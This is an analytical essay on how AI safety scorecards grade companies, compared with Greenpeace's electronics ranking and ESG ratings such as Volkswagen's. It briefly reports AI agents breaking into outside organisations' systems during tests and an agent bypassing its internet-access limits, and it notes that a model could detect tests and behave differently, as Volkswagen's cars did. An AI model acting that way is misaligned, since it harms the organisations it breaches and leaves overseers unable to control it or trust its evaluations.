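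The brief doesn't answer Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would let less careful companies set the pace. That argument may be right, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it still has a lead, can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and has a commercial interest in concluding that the race is close. The institute makes a similar complaint about the companies' recent statements in favour of a pause, which all depend on companies in several countries stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. None of the statements defines what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

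### What happened to the grades

Reviewers called the withdrawal of the pledges a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change, and it asked Google DeepMind to reverse its own.

The overall grades changed little after the pledges were withdrawn. Anthropic kept its C+, and its score slipped from 2.67 to 2.66. Meta, the other company that had weakened its pledge since the previous edition, rose from a D to a D+. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Anthropic and Meta therefore ranked first and fourth of nine, although both had removed their pause commitments in the previous six months. Anthropic's risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, so its combined score in the other five domains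 must have risen between editions to keep its overall score almost unchanged.

One reason is the reviewers' scale. A framework earns a B if it is robust, covers the main risks and has defined thresholds and oversight, with minor gaps. The criteria don't include whether the company has kept the promises in earlier versions. Reviewers could consider this, and some clearly did in their comments, but the scale applies to the current document. The revisions in which Anthropic and Meta withdrew promises also earned them credit for other changes. Anthropic now promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed its own procedures, and it requires its board and the trust that helps to oversee the company to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Meta's new framework earned praise for its analysis of how attacks might unfold.

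The other reason is that the overall score is the mean of six domain scores. Lowering Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter would have reduced its overall score by only 0.17, to 2.49, which is still a C+. The reviewers would have had to lower the framework grade from a B- to a D- or an F to bring the overall grade down to a C. The pledge is also only part of what they consider in that domain. If it had counted as one of four equal indicators and had gone from a B to an F, Anthropic's overall score would have fallen by about 0.13.

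Small changes matter more for a company near a grade boundary. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, and a C starts at 2.0. If one of three reviewers had marked its framework one step lower, such as a C instead of a C+, its overall grade would have dropped to a C-. Meta would have kept its D even if one of three reviewers had marked it a full letter lower. Whether a withdrawn promise affects the overall grade therefore depends partly on luck.

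Narrower ratings also change little when a company withdraws a pause pledge. SaferAI gave Anthropic's previous policy 34% overall and 50% for its rules on halting development, one of 65 criteria. If that criterion had average weight, cutting its score to zero would have lowered the total by less than one percentage point.

The institute compares the old and new pause wording most directly in its sheets on existential safety, where the low grades may partly reflect the retreat. But Meta already has an F there, so its grade can't fall if it gets worse. Greenpeace's ranking of electronics makers had a separate deduction for broken promises, but the index does not.

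The institute's written findings probably hurt the companies that withdrew their pledges more than its grades did. Axios put the abandoned pledges in its headline and opening sentence, and reported Anthropic's first place further down. Readers of the article would learn that Anthropic had broken with its earlier policy. The table alone would not have shown this, because Anthropic received the same C+ as in the previous two editions.

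The institute graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 29 April, but the policy kept changing. The changelog in a later copy from Anthropic lists version 3.3 on 26 May, eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and version 3.4 on 8 July.

### The summer's incidents and pauses

The institute rated OpenAI highest on risk assessment, citing its broad tests and varied outside testers. Within days of the index's release, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that this happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic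 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are a poor test of the grades. When the reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, the Hugging Face break-in hadn't happened, and outsiders didn't know about Anthropic's. One accident also can't show that a judgement about risk was wrong, just as one house fire doesn't show that an insurer set the wrong premium. Comparing companies by their incidents would be unfair too, because companies with more capable agents have more chances of this kind of accident, and a company that reports its accidents looks worse than one that hides them.

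The index may not have measured the right things. Its six risk assessment indicators describe how a company tests its models, but none covers whether the tests are safe to run. A company could lead the domain by testing more than its rivals, which would also create more opportunities for a test to go wrong.

The reviewers' comments addressed the problem more directly than their grades did. They complained that companies were neglecting the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before such use. The comments drew attention to what models do before their release, though they didn't predict the Hugging Face break-in.

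Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed government websites.

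Tegmark's claim that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies dates from July, before any of these pauses, so it isn't evidence that grades contributed to them. A serious incident is reason enough to stop training, so unless someone inside a company connects a pause to its grade, the pauses don't support the claim that grades push companies to improve. They also don't support treating written pledges as a guide to behaviour, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February but paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

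## Greenpeace's ranking of electronics makers

Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group, began ranking electronics makers in 2006 while insisting that none of them was green. Its Guide to Greener Electronics is the closest older parallel to the AI scorecards.

Greenpeace published the first edition of its ranking on 25 August 2006, and its campaigner Iza Kruszewska hoped it would set off "a race to the top", the phrase Amodei now uses for Anthropic's strategy. The companies scored 4 out of 10 on average, and Greenpeace (2006) concluded that the industry had a long way to go before it could claim to be green.

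### How Greenpeace worked out the scores

In the first edition, Greenpeace judged 14 makers of computers and mobile phones on toxic chemicals and recycling. It cared most about PVC, the vinyl plastic used in cables, and brominated flame retardants (BFRs), which make plastics and circuit boards harder to set alight. Greenpeace argued that nobody could recycle old electronics safely until companies stopped using such substances.

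A company could earn up to three marks on each criterion, except that having models on sale without PVC or BFRs could earn up to six. Greenpeace converted the total, out of 30, to a mark out of ten. It used almost only public information, so that the public could hold companies to what they had said.

In June 2008, Greenpeace added energy criteria and tightened the others, which raised the maximum score to 51. The June 2009 edition of its *Guide to Greener Electronics* lists all the criteria.

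| Subject | Maximum marks | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | 18 | A precautionary policy, a system for managing chemicals, dates for phasing them out, models already free of PVC or BFRs |
| Electronic waste | 15 | Accepting responsibility for the cost of recycling, taking back old products, telling customers how to return them, reporting amounts recycled, using recycled plastic |
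| Energy | 18 | Support for mandatory emission cuts, disclosure of emissions, targets for cutting them, renewable energy, efficient products |

Greenpeace had published ten editions by November 2008 and continued roughly quarterly until 2010. It then rewrote the criteria and published new editions in November 2011 and November 2012. The next table gives scores and rankings for four of the companies.

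| Company | August 2006 | A later score | Place in November 2011 | Place in November 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 7 (joint 1st) | 7.5 (June 2009) | 3rd | 3rd |
| Dell | 7 (joint 1st) | 7.3 (2007) | 2nd | 5th |
| HP | 5.7 (3rd) | 3.5 (June 2009) | 1st, with 5.9 | 2nd |
| Apple | 2.7 (11th) | 5.3 (mid-2007) | 4th | 6th, with 4.6 |

The 2006 scores come from Greenpeace (2008), a later copy of the first ranking, with HP's penalty from the following month added back. The Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard tops Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2011) and iClarified's *Apple Drops to Sixth Place in Greenpeace's Guide to Greener Electronics* (2012) reported the last two rankings.

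Greenpeace changed its criteria in 2008 and 2011, so HP's scores of 5.7 in 2006 and 5.9 in 2011 are not directly comparable. The 2008 change lowered scores so much that most companies ended up under 5. Nokia ranked first with 7.3 in December 2006 and scored 7.5 in 2009 under the harder criteria, which is more impressive than the 0.2-point rise suggests.

### Apple's promise

In December 2006 Apple's score was still 2.7, but it had fallen from 11th place to last. Kruszewska said in a Greenpeace (2006) press release that Apple had made "absolutely no improvements" in three months, while most of its competitors had improved. According to MediaPost's *Jobs Tries to Promote Greener Apple with Open Letter*, Apple came last again in April 2007.

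Greenpeace was also running a campaign called Green my Apple, aimed at Apple's customers. It published supporters' designs online and took a stall to a Mac trade fair in London, where the organisers shut the stall down, according to Greenpeace's *Greening of Apple* (2007). About 50,000 Mac users wrote to Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive. Greenpeace had picked Apple for its influence on the rest of the industry, according to *Greening Apple Computers*, a case study of the campaign.

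On 2 May 2007 Jobs published an open letter, "A Greener Apple", which Hexus reproduced. He said Apple would remove PVC and BFRs from its products by the end of 2008, while Dell and Lenovo were planning to do so in 2009 and HP had not given a date. He apologised for not having told people about Apple's plans. Much of the change was that Apple now disclosed those plans, since it had been developing substitutes for several years and had already shipped more than three million iPods with a BFR-free material in their circuit boards.

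By the middle of the year Greenpeace had almost doubled Apple's score, to 5.3, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Apple hadn't yet completed the phase-out, but at the time a company could earn up to three marks out of 30 for setting a date to stop using PVC, and up to three more for setting one for BFRs. The two dates alone could therefore add up to 2 points to a score out of ten.

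It's hard to say how much of this was due to the ranking. The letter came a month after Apple's second last place and compared Apple with named rivals, as one would expect from a company worried about its position. But it also came in the middle of the Green my Apple campaign. Shareholders had filed resolutions on electronic waste, and Jobs had met their main sponsors shortly before the letter, according to EcoWatch. Another group, the Computer TakeBack Campaign, had been criticising Apple too, according to Trellis' *Steve Jobs Addresses Apple's Enviro-Critics*. With four sources of pressure within a few months, the Apple case can't show what a ranking does by itself.

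The other companies are better evidence of the Guide's effect, because none of them faced a campaign on the scale of Green my Apple. Between August and December 2006, Motorola rose from 13th place to fourth, Fujitsu-Siemens from tenth to third, Acer from 12th to seventh, and Lenovo from last to eighth. Kruszewska credited the Guide and said that companies seemed to respond to "competition rather than conscience". However, Greenpeace had been talking to the leading manufacturers about chemicals since 2002, and HP had changed its policy in March 2006, before the ranking existed. The improvements were also mostly to companies' policies. Lenovo's score rose from 1.3 in the first edition to 7.3 in 2007, then fell to 2.5 in September 2009 after the company went back on its promise.

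Apple largely kept its promise. In October 2007 Greenpeace found bromine in half of the iPhone components it analysed, but Scientific American noted that the pledge apparently didn't cover products already in the pipeline. By early 2009 the only exception was power cords, because Apple had not yet obtained safety certification for PVC-free ones. Greenpeace said that if Apple had solved the problems, there was "no excuse" for HP, Dell, Lenovo, Acer and Toshiba not to follow (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Jobs touts Apple's environmental progress, Greenpeace gives thumbs up*). Apple wasn't in first place when Greenpeace made it the example. In the autumn of 2008 it had 4.1 points, which put it in the red part of Greenpeace's chart.

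### A point off for a broken promise

From the first edition, Greenpeace warned that it would give penalty points to any company it caught lying, applying double standards or otherwise misbehaving. It deducted these from the final score out of ten. Under the 2008 criteria, one penalty point therefore cancelled just over five of the 51 marks, more than a company could earn on any criterion that didn't count double.

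Within weeks, Greenpeace cut HP's score from 5.7 to 4.7, which moved the company from third place to sixth. HP had claimed that it no longer used decaBDE, a brominated flame retardant, but Greenpeace's scientists found some in an HP laptop. HP investigated and published an explanation of how the chemical had got there and what the company had done to prevent a repeat, and Greenpeace lifted the penalty by December.

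The second time, HP had backed out of a promise to remove PVC and BFRs from its computing products by the end of 2009. It told Greenpeace in a February 2009 call that it would miss that deadline. Dell and Lenovo had backtracked too. According to Channel Daily News, HP moved its deadline to 2011 and Lenovo to the end of 2010, while Dell dropped its deadline. Greenpeace took a point from each company in the March 2009 edition.

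HP's scores over the following months were:

| Edition | Before penalty | Penalty | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 14th |
| September 2009 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 14th |
| January 2010 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 11th |

Greenpeace lifted HP's penalty in September because the company had launched the ProBook 5310m, a laptop free of PVC and BFRs except in its power supply and cable, according to Evertiq's *Green points for HP and Apple; Nokia still top-of-the-class*. HP had not met its original promise, which covered all its new computers, because it had produced only one such model. Dell and Lenovo, which had by then postponed their own promises indefinitely, kept their penalties.

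HP rose from 16th to 14th in June because it had gained marks on energy, even though it still carried the penalty for breaking its promise. It stayed 14th in September, when it made amends and got the point back. Readers could not see the penalty or its removal from the ranking alone.

We also can't credit the laptop to the penalty alone. Chemistry World's *Greenpeace launches worldwide protest as HP backpedals on commitment* reported that Greenpeace had organised protests against HP in several countries that summer, and that its activists had relabelled the company "Hazardous Products". But the penalty did give HP a specific way to regain a full point, by putting a cleaner computer on sale, and HP did so within about six months of losing it.

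HP thought the penalty unfair. In GreenMonk's *HP Claims Greenpeace Critique Unfair*, an analyst whose clients included HP and Dell wondered whether Greenpeace was treating statements of direction as formal commitments and punishing companies for making them. Doing so would discourage companies from making promises. But companies that set no date got no marks for setting one, and the analyst accepted that HP and Dell were marketing their environmental record heavily enough to deserve closer scrutiny.

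Greenpeace also penalised companies near the top. In September 2009 LGE fell from fourth place to 11th after postponing its phase-out in televisions and monitors. Nokia lost a point in December 2007 after Greenpeace tested what the company did in practice. In mid-2008, according to Out-Law, a penalty over its take-back of old phones in India kept it from first place. By November 2008 it was first again, with the maximum mark for its take-back programme. Nokia's case is the best evidence in the Guide that grading pushes even the leader to improve, though Nokia may have been planning the changes anyway.

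### What companies did with a good place

Nokia publicized its ranking even when it was third. Its March 2008 notice, *Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2008), is still on a website that Microsoft runs. Greenpeace had taken a point off Nokia for misbehaviour three months earlier, but Nokia could still use a good ranking for publicity.

Greenpeace responded by continuing to criticise whichever company was ahead. Its June 2009 chart had the question "Who will be first to go green?" above a scale on which Nokia was first with 7.5. The same edition described Nokia's recycling rate of 3 to 5% as "very poor" and gave the company no marks for using recycled plastic. When scores fell in 2008, Greenpeace published a list of what a company would have to do before it could seriously claim to be green, including phasing out toxic chemicals, recycling more of its old products and reducing its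 effect on the climate. Raising the standard also helped. The leading company in 2011 scored 5.9, and the Los Angeles Times reported its score as well as its rank.

We don't know how many shoppers took first place as an endorsement. Greenpeace said the Guide didn't show which phone was greenest, because it graded companies, not products. Few shoppers were probably paying attention to the subject. *Greening Apple Computers* cites a survey done for HP in which 95% of American consumers didn't know what "e-waste" meant. If so, the Guide can't have done much to reassure ordinary shoppers about the leader or to put pressure on companies through them. The pressure would have come from the press, rivals and committed customers, like the Mac users who wrote to Jobs.

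### Promises and conduct

Jobs himself made the most common criticism of the Guide at Apple's shareholder meeting in May 2007, a week or so after his letter. He told Greenpeace that it rated companies on their plans for "the distant future, not what they are doing today", according to TechRadar's *Apple hits back at Greenpeace*. He had an interest in discrediting the ranking, but the early scores support his criticism. Dell shared first place in 2006 and scored 7.3 in 2007 without a model free of PVC and BFRs. Apple gained 2.6 points in the edition after its promise, but no points for releasing iPods free of both in 2008, as Greenpeace acknowledged in a statement on Scoop.

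Greenpeace replied to critics in November 2006 that a public promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. It tested products in laboratories and tried out take-back schemes to check whether companies kept their promises, and it deducted points when they didn't. This defence works well for decaBDE in a laptop, which Greenpeace could find as soon as the laptop was on sale, but less well for a promise with a distant date. Dell earned marks for its 2009 target for about two years before Greenpeace could deduct any.

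The 2008 criteria reduced the problem. Greenpeace merged the two phase-out dates into one criterion, so a promise to end the use of PVC and BFRs was worth at most 0.6 points instead of 2. By a rough count, 21 of the 51 marks were for policies, targets and public positions, 3 were for disclosing emissions, and 27 were for actions, such as selling cleaner models or taking back old products. In June 2009 Nokia earned about three quarters of the marks for policies, targets and positions, and about the same share of the marks for actions. HP earned just over half of the former but only a third of the latter.

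Apple continued to object. In September 2009 it published more about the environmental effects of its products and argued that critics should judge companies on actions instead of promises, as MacRumors' *Apple Launches New Environmental Publicity Initiative* (2009) reported. In January 2010 Greenpeace published a separate chart of companies that were selling products free of the chemicals. Apple ranked first on that chart but fifth in the Guide, with a score of 5.1, mainly because it still disclosed little about its suppliers and its future plans. In 2011 Greenpeace rewrote the criteria again to give priority to what companies did, but it kept some marks for targets on the grounds that they show what a company intends to do next.

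## Sustainability ratings of listed companies

Greenpeace ranked fewer than 20 electronics makers and campaigned against some of them at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the ranking achieved by itself. Agencies that sell sustainability ratings, which investors often call ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings, cover thousands of companies and run no such campaigns. Researchers can therefore compare rated companies with unrated ones.

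### Polluters with a poor rating

KLD Research and Analytics, an American agency, began rating companies around 1990, when it set up a share index for socially responsible investors. Its analysts read regulatory filings, company reports and press coverage, and spoke to managers. They gave companies "strengths" and "concerns" on the environment and six other subjects. A company could earn a strength for recycling, for example, and a concern for its hazardous waste. In 2001 KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed companies in the United States, and in 2003 to the next 2,000.

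Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study how several hundred companies responded to KLD's ratings. They counted a rating as poor if the company had at least one environmental concern and no strengths. According to the summary in Sharkey and Bromley's *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), newly rated companies with poor ratings then cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain.

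Many pollution cuts are cheap. Sharkey and Bromley list some that companies had reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An electronics company released less lead after it started replacing its solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. At a chemicals company, shift supervisors began looking for leaks every four hours.

The emissions figures come from factories' own reports rather than from KLD. American law requires factories in certain industries to report every year how much they release of some 650 chemicals, and the EPA inspects sites and can fine companies that break the rules. Researchers can therefore check whether a company became cleaner without relying on the rating agency.

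There is a good argument that the ratings caused the cuts. KLD chose companies by market capitalization, which had nothing to do with how much they polluted, and the companies had no say in it. If companies could have volunteered, those already planning to clean up might have been the first to do so, and their later improvement would have looked like an effect of the rating.

But the design has weak points. Companies without a rating were mostly smaller, so anything that affected large and small companies differently in those years could look like an effect of the ratings. KLD also added companies in only two years, 2001 and 2003, so Sharkey and Bromley, who studied the same expansion, could not completely separate the effect of a rating from whatever else happened then. They allowed only for a steady trend in emissions. KLD didn't choose companies by how much they polluted, but it did use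 emissions data to rate them. A company that had an unusually dirty year was more likely to get a concern, and its emissions would probably have fallen the next year even without the rating.

Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, mostly manufacturers, mines and utilities. Like Chatterji and Toffel, they found that poorly rated companies cut their emissions by more than unrated ones. Companies with better ratings did too, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. Most of the better-rated companies were neutral, with neither strengths nor concerns. The attention that comes with any rating may matter more than a bad mark, or the larger companies may have had some other reason to cut emissions in those years. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is consistent with the first explanation, since companies with an earlier grade were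 only about a point ahead of newcomers.

### When competitors get ratings

Sharkey and Bromley mainly studied whether a company changes its behaviour when its competitors get ratings. They identified competitors by comparing the product descriptions in annual filings. A company's emissions were about 6.6% lower for each additional percentage point of its competitors that had a rating.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the estimate implies that rating another ten competitors out of a hundred would halve a company's emissions. It uses the logarithm of emissions, and on that scale a fall from 10,000 pounds to zero counts for about 13 times as much as a fall from 10,000 to 5,000. A few companies that stopped releasing a chemical altogether could therefore produce a very large average.

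The table shows where Sharkey and Bromley found lower emissions among companies with more rated competitors. They tested competition and regulation separately. The highly regulated industries were mining, oil, paper, chemicals, metals and utilities.

| Company's own rating | Less competitive industry | More competitive industry | Less regulated industry | Highly regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
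| Poor | No clear change | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

The top row fits the pressure claim least well, because poorly rated companies, which a rating is supposed to shame, responded only when competition or regulation was also strong. In competitive industries, poorly rated companies with an average share of rated competitors emitted more than unrated ones. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have decided to put sales ahead of the environment.

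Unrated companies responded only in highly regulated industries. They may have expected to be rated soon, or learned from competitors in the same trade associations. Sharkey and Bromley compare this to a study that found fining a few companies reduced water pollution across a state. They conclude that ratings complement regulation and competition but can't be relied on to replace them.

Companies could have reported lower emissions without making any cuts. To test this, Sharkey and Bromley compared companies in states where authorities inspected a large share of factories with companies in states where they inspected a smaller share. Lying is riskier where inspections are common, so if the cuts were fictitious, the reported cuts should have been smaller there, but they weren't. The test is rough, because the inspection data dated from 2009 and Sharkey and Bromley assigned each company to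 the state where it had its headquarters, which may not be where its factories were.

### What a good rating is worth

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel's *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?* (2009) found that KLD's "concern" ratings summarised a company's past environmental record fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. The paper found that KLD's "strength" ratings didn't accurately predict either pollution or violations. The ratings were therefore more reliable for avoiding the worst companies than for finding the best.

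A good rating can also lead a company to behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research in which companies gave less to charity after raters recognised them as generous. The companies may have felt that they had done enough, or worried that shareholders would think they were giving away too much. The legitimation claim predicts something similar for a company ranked first, but a company can cut charitable giving more quickly than a car maker or an AI developer can drop a safety process.

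### Volkswagen and the best in class

KLD could give every company in an industry a concern. The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which investors also use, instead select companies that meet certain sustainability criteria better than most of their industry peers, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Sustainability Indices Methodology*. This is called best-in-class selection. In 2015 the main index aimed to include the top 10% in each industry among 2,500 of the world's largest companies, according to Autoblog's *VW stock delisted from Dow Jones Sustainability Index* (2015).

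Such an index always includes companies from every industry, however badly the industry is doing. The scores of oil and gas companies dropped by about 6% in the 2015 review, the third-largest decline of any industry (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2015), but an oil company could still earn a place by doing better than the others. The 2026 review added Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, and removed Microsoft (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). The index never compares the two, so this doesn't mean that Enbridge is more sustainable than Microsoft. In February 2025, S&P gave the index family a more accurate name, the Dow Jones Best-in-Class Indices.

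RobecoSAM, a Swiss investment firm, assessed the companies on more than 100 criteria and named a leader in each of 24 industry groups. In 2015 it named Volkswagen the leader among car makers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Model years 2009–2015 | Volkswagen's diesel cars in the US carry software that cheats emissions tests |
| September 2013 | RobecoSAM names Volkswagen the leading car maker for the first time |
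| 2014 | University researchers measure high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use |
| 10 September 2015 | S&P and RobecoSAM publish the results of the annual review |
| 11 September 2015 | Volkswagen announces that it is again the leader, with 91 points out of 100 |
| 18 September 2015 | The EPA accuses Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act |
| 29 September 2015 | The index committee announces that it will remove Volkswagen |
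| 6 October 2015 | The removal takes effect |

Volkswagen (2015) said it had come first among 33 car companies, with 93 points for economic sustainability, 91 for social and 89 for ecological. It got full marks for codes of conduct, compliance and anti-corruption, and for climate strategy. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, said the result confirmed that the company was on its way to becoming the world's most sustainable car maker in the long term.

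A week later the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions while they were being driven.

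Under the index's rules, a potential scandal automatically starts a review of how far the company was involved and how it is responding. The committee then removed Volkswagen from all the indices, and the company lost its title as industry leader, according to Mondo Visione's *Volkswagen AG To Be Removed From The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices* (2015). Removal is a much heavier penalty than the single point Greenpeace deducted for a broken promise, but the rules that S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) published ten years later still left it to the committee's discretion.

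In September 2016 BMW Group (2016) announced that it was the world's most sustainable car company, a title Volkswagen had held. The announcement looked much like Volkswagen's, even though the industry's biggest scandal in years had just shown that the assessment could miss systematic cheating.

Volkswagen had used its ranking in a way that fits the legitimation claim. Its 2013 announcement, reproduced in Automotive World's *Volkswagen becomes world’s most sustainable automotive group*, had "Endorsement and motivation" under the headline. In its annual report for 2014, Volkswagen wrote that the highest scores send "a clear signal to its stakeholders" and make a company more attractive as an employer. An engineer choosing between car makers could have taken the ranking as a reason to choose Volkswagen while it was cheating.

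The Volkswagen case supports the legitimation claim only in part. The award can't have caused the fraud, because cars with the software were on sale several years before the first award, and there is no evidence that it delayed the fraud's discovery. The claim also applies to companies with poor marks, whereas Volkswagen scored 91 out of 100. Publishing the score more prominently than the rank wouldn't have warned anyone, because the score was wrong too. Anthropic's position is nearly the opposite, since it ranks first with marks that the graders call inadequate.

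RobecoSAM gave Volkswagen full marks for compliance while the company was breaking the law on a large scale, which suggests that the criterion captured policies and procedures better than conduct. Across all industries, companies scored highest in 2015 on codes of conduct and compliance and lowest on operational eco-efficiency, which covers energy, water and waste. It is easier to write a code of conduct than to use less energy. Similarly, SaferAI's marks for what AI companies promise are not evidence of what they do.

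BP is a second, weaker example. The same indices included it until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, but the spill was an accident, whereas Volkswagen had been deceiving regulators for years. BP's membership does show that an index of the best companies in each industry will include oil companies, however much damage the industry does.

### Agencies that disagree

RobecoSAM was one of several agencies rating Volkswagen. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies, including KLD and S&P Global, which had taken over RobecoSAM's assessment. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. At 0.54, one agency's scores explain only about 29% of the variation in another's.

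Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources:

- Measurement, meaning that agencies assess the same subject with different indicators, accounted for 56%. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Scope, meaning that agencies cover different subjects, accounted for 38%.
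- Weights, meaning that agencies consider the same subjects more or less important, accounted for 6%.

They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to give it better marks on individual subjects. If so, a long list of criteria provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

Differences in weights account for a small share of the disagreement between ratings, though weights are what people tend to argue about. Investors can adjust for different weights if an agency publishes its marks on each subject, but they can't easily adjust for agencies reaching different conclusions about the same company's labour practices.

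When rating agencies disagree, a company can choose which rating to quote. Suppose six agencies' scores follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.54. Nearly six companies in ten would then be in the top quarter of at least one agency's ratings, compared with a quarter of companies if the agencies agreed completely.

In its annual report for 2017, after the diesel emissions scandal, Volkswagen acknowledged that several agencies that had ranked it at the top had downgraded or removed it. The next sentence reported an A– from CDP, which rates companies on what they disclose about their effect on the climate. A company under less scrutiny could have left out the downgrades.

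Companies in many industries now face several kinds of rater at once. *Expert Critics, Rankings, and Review Aggregators* (Sharkey, Hsu and Kovács, 2022) describes how media rankings and websites that collect customer reviews have joined the expert critics who once dominated. The AI safety scorecards all put Anthropic first, but their marks for it range from 27% to 82%, so it can still choose among them.

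### What applies to AI companies

The studies of KLD's ratings depend on a measure of pollution that existed before the ratings and that companies had to report by law. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly figure for how much risk each AI developer creates, so the only sign that a company has improved may be a better grade from the scorecard itself. Researchers could more easily measure narrower outcomes, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. They would have to run the tests themselves, in conditions the developer can't predict, because a model could be built to behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars were.

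The AI scorecards also lack a good comparison group because they cover most of the leading developers, whereas KLD left thousands of companies without a rating for a few years. A study like Chatterji and Toffel's would need a grader to extend its coverage to many smaller AI companies, chosen by a rule unrelated to their safety.

The results on cheap improvements probably carry over to AI companies. A company that can publish a whistleblowing policy in a few weeks has as much reason to do so as a factory has to check for leaks. Protecting model weights against state hackers, or stopping development while rivals continue, costs far more, and none of the studies of KLD's ratings suggests that a bad grade is enough to make a company do either. Companies may also concentrate on whatever earns points. Sharkey and Bromley describe how American law schools first condemned a magazine's rankings and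 then turned to activities that improved their position, even when the benefit to students was less clear.

Investors are a less reliable source of pressure on AI companies. KLD's main customers had already decided to use its ratings when choosing shares. An investor who disapproves of Google DeepMind can't sell it without selling the rest of its parent company, Alphabet, and anyone who wanted to avoid OpenAI or Anthropic while they were raising money privately had no shares to sell. Businesses that buy AI models are more like KLD's investors, because they can buy from another supplier and some already ask suppliers about transparency.

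Regulators were already inspecting factories and fining polluters when KLD began rating companies, and this may be the most important difference between its ratings and AI safety scorecards. Poorly rated companies in less regulated industries didn't clean up when their competitors got ratings. California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes the framework, and the law has no history of inspections behind it. In Volkswagen's case, the index committee acted only after university researchers had measured the cars' emissions and regulators had accused the company.

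## Whether a ranking presses every company or endorses the first

The people who grade AI companies see grades as a more limited tool than regulation. In its two-page summary of the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute says that competition may favour profit over safety, so the institute makes companies' practices easy to compare, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

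Its chair, Max Tegmark, thinks this pressure has a limit. He told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" because competitors would overtake any company that stopped. He said the only lasting solution is binding safety standards for everyone. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, expects companies that govern themselves to break more and more of their promises. Both think grades improve companies somewhat but can't replace a law.

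Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, told TIME in 2024 that he wanted to develop a clear standard for managing risk. A standard can be useful even if no company responds to its grade, since legislators can copy the standard into rules and insurers can copy it into contracts. His case for grading therefore depends less than Tegmark's on whether companies care about their reputation.

### The case against, and how much of it is inference

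The Future of Life Institute reports a complaint from its own panel about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. This is one of the closest statements of the legitimation claim, although the complaint was about the companies' narrow definitions of risk, not the index. A ranking gives the top company the same kind of comparison, and it is more convincing from an outsider than from the company itself.

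In Cumming's announcement of the previous edition, Stuart Russell, who is also on the panel, asked for proof that companies could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI below one in a hundred million, the level he gives for nuclear reactors. He said they instead admit the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. Even spread over thirty years, a one-in-ten risk would be more than 300,000 times his limit each year. The differences between companies look small by that standard, so someone who accepts it has little reason to care which company comes first.

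Most other objections are to supporting Anthropic, and applying them to scorecards is an inference. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's "top" is still inadequate, but he is criticizing the company's strategy of leading a race, not outsiders who give it a C+. Groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, could object that any ranking implies there is an acceptable way to build it. But these campaigners and graders can also be allies. When Russell warned a UN conference about AI in July 2026, Axios quoted him from a post by PauseAI's Maxime Fournes.

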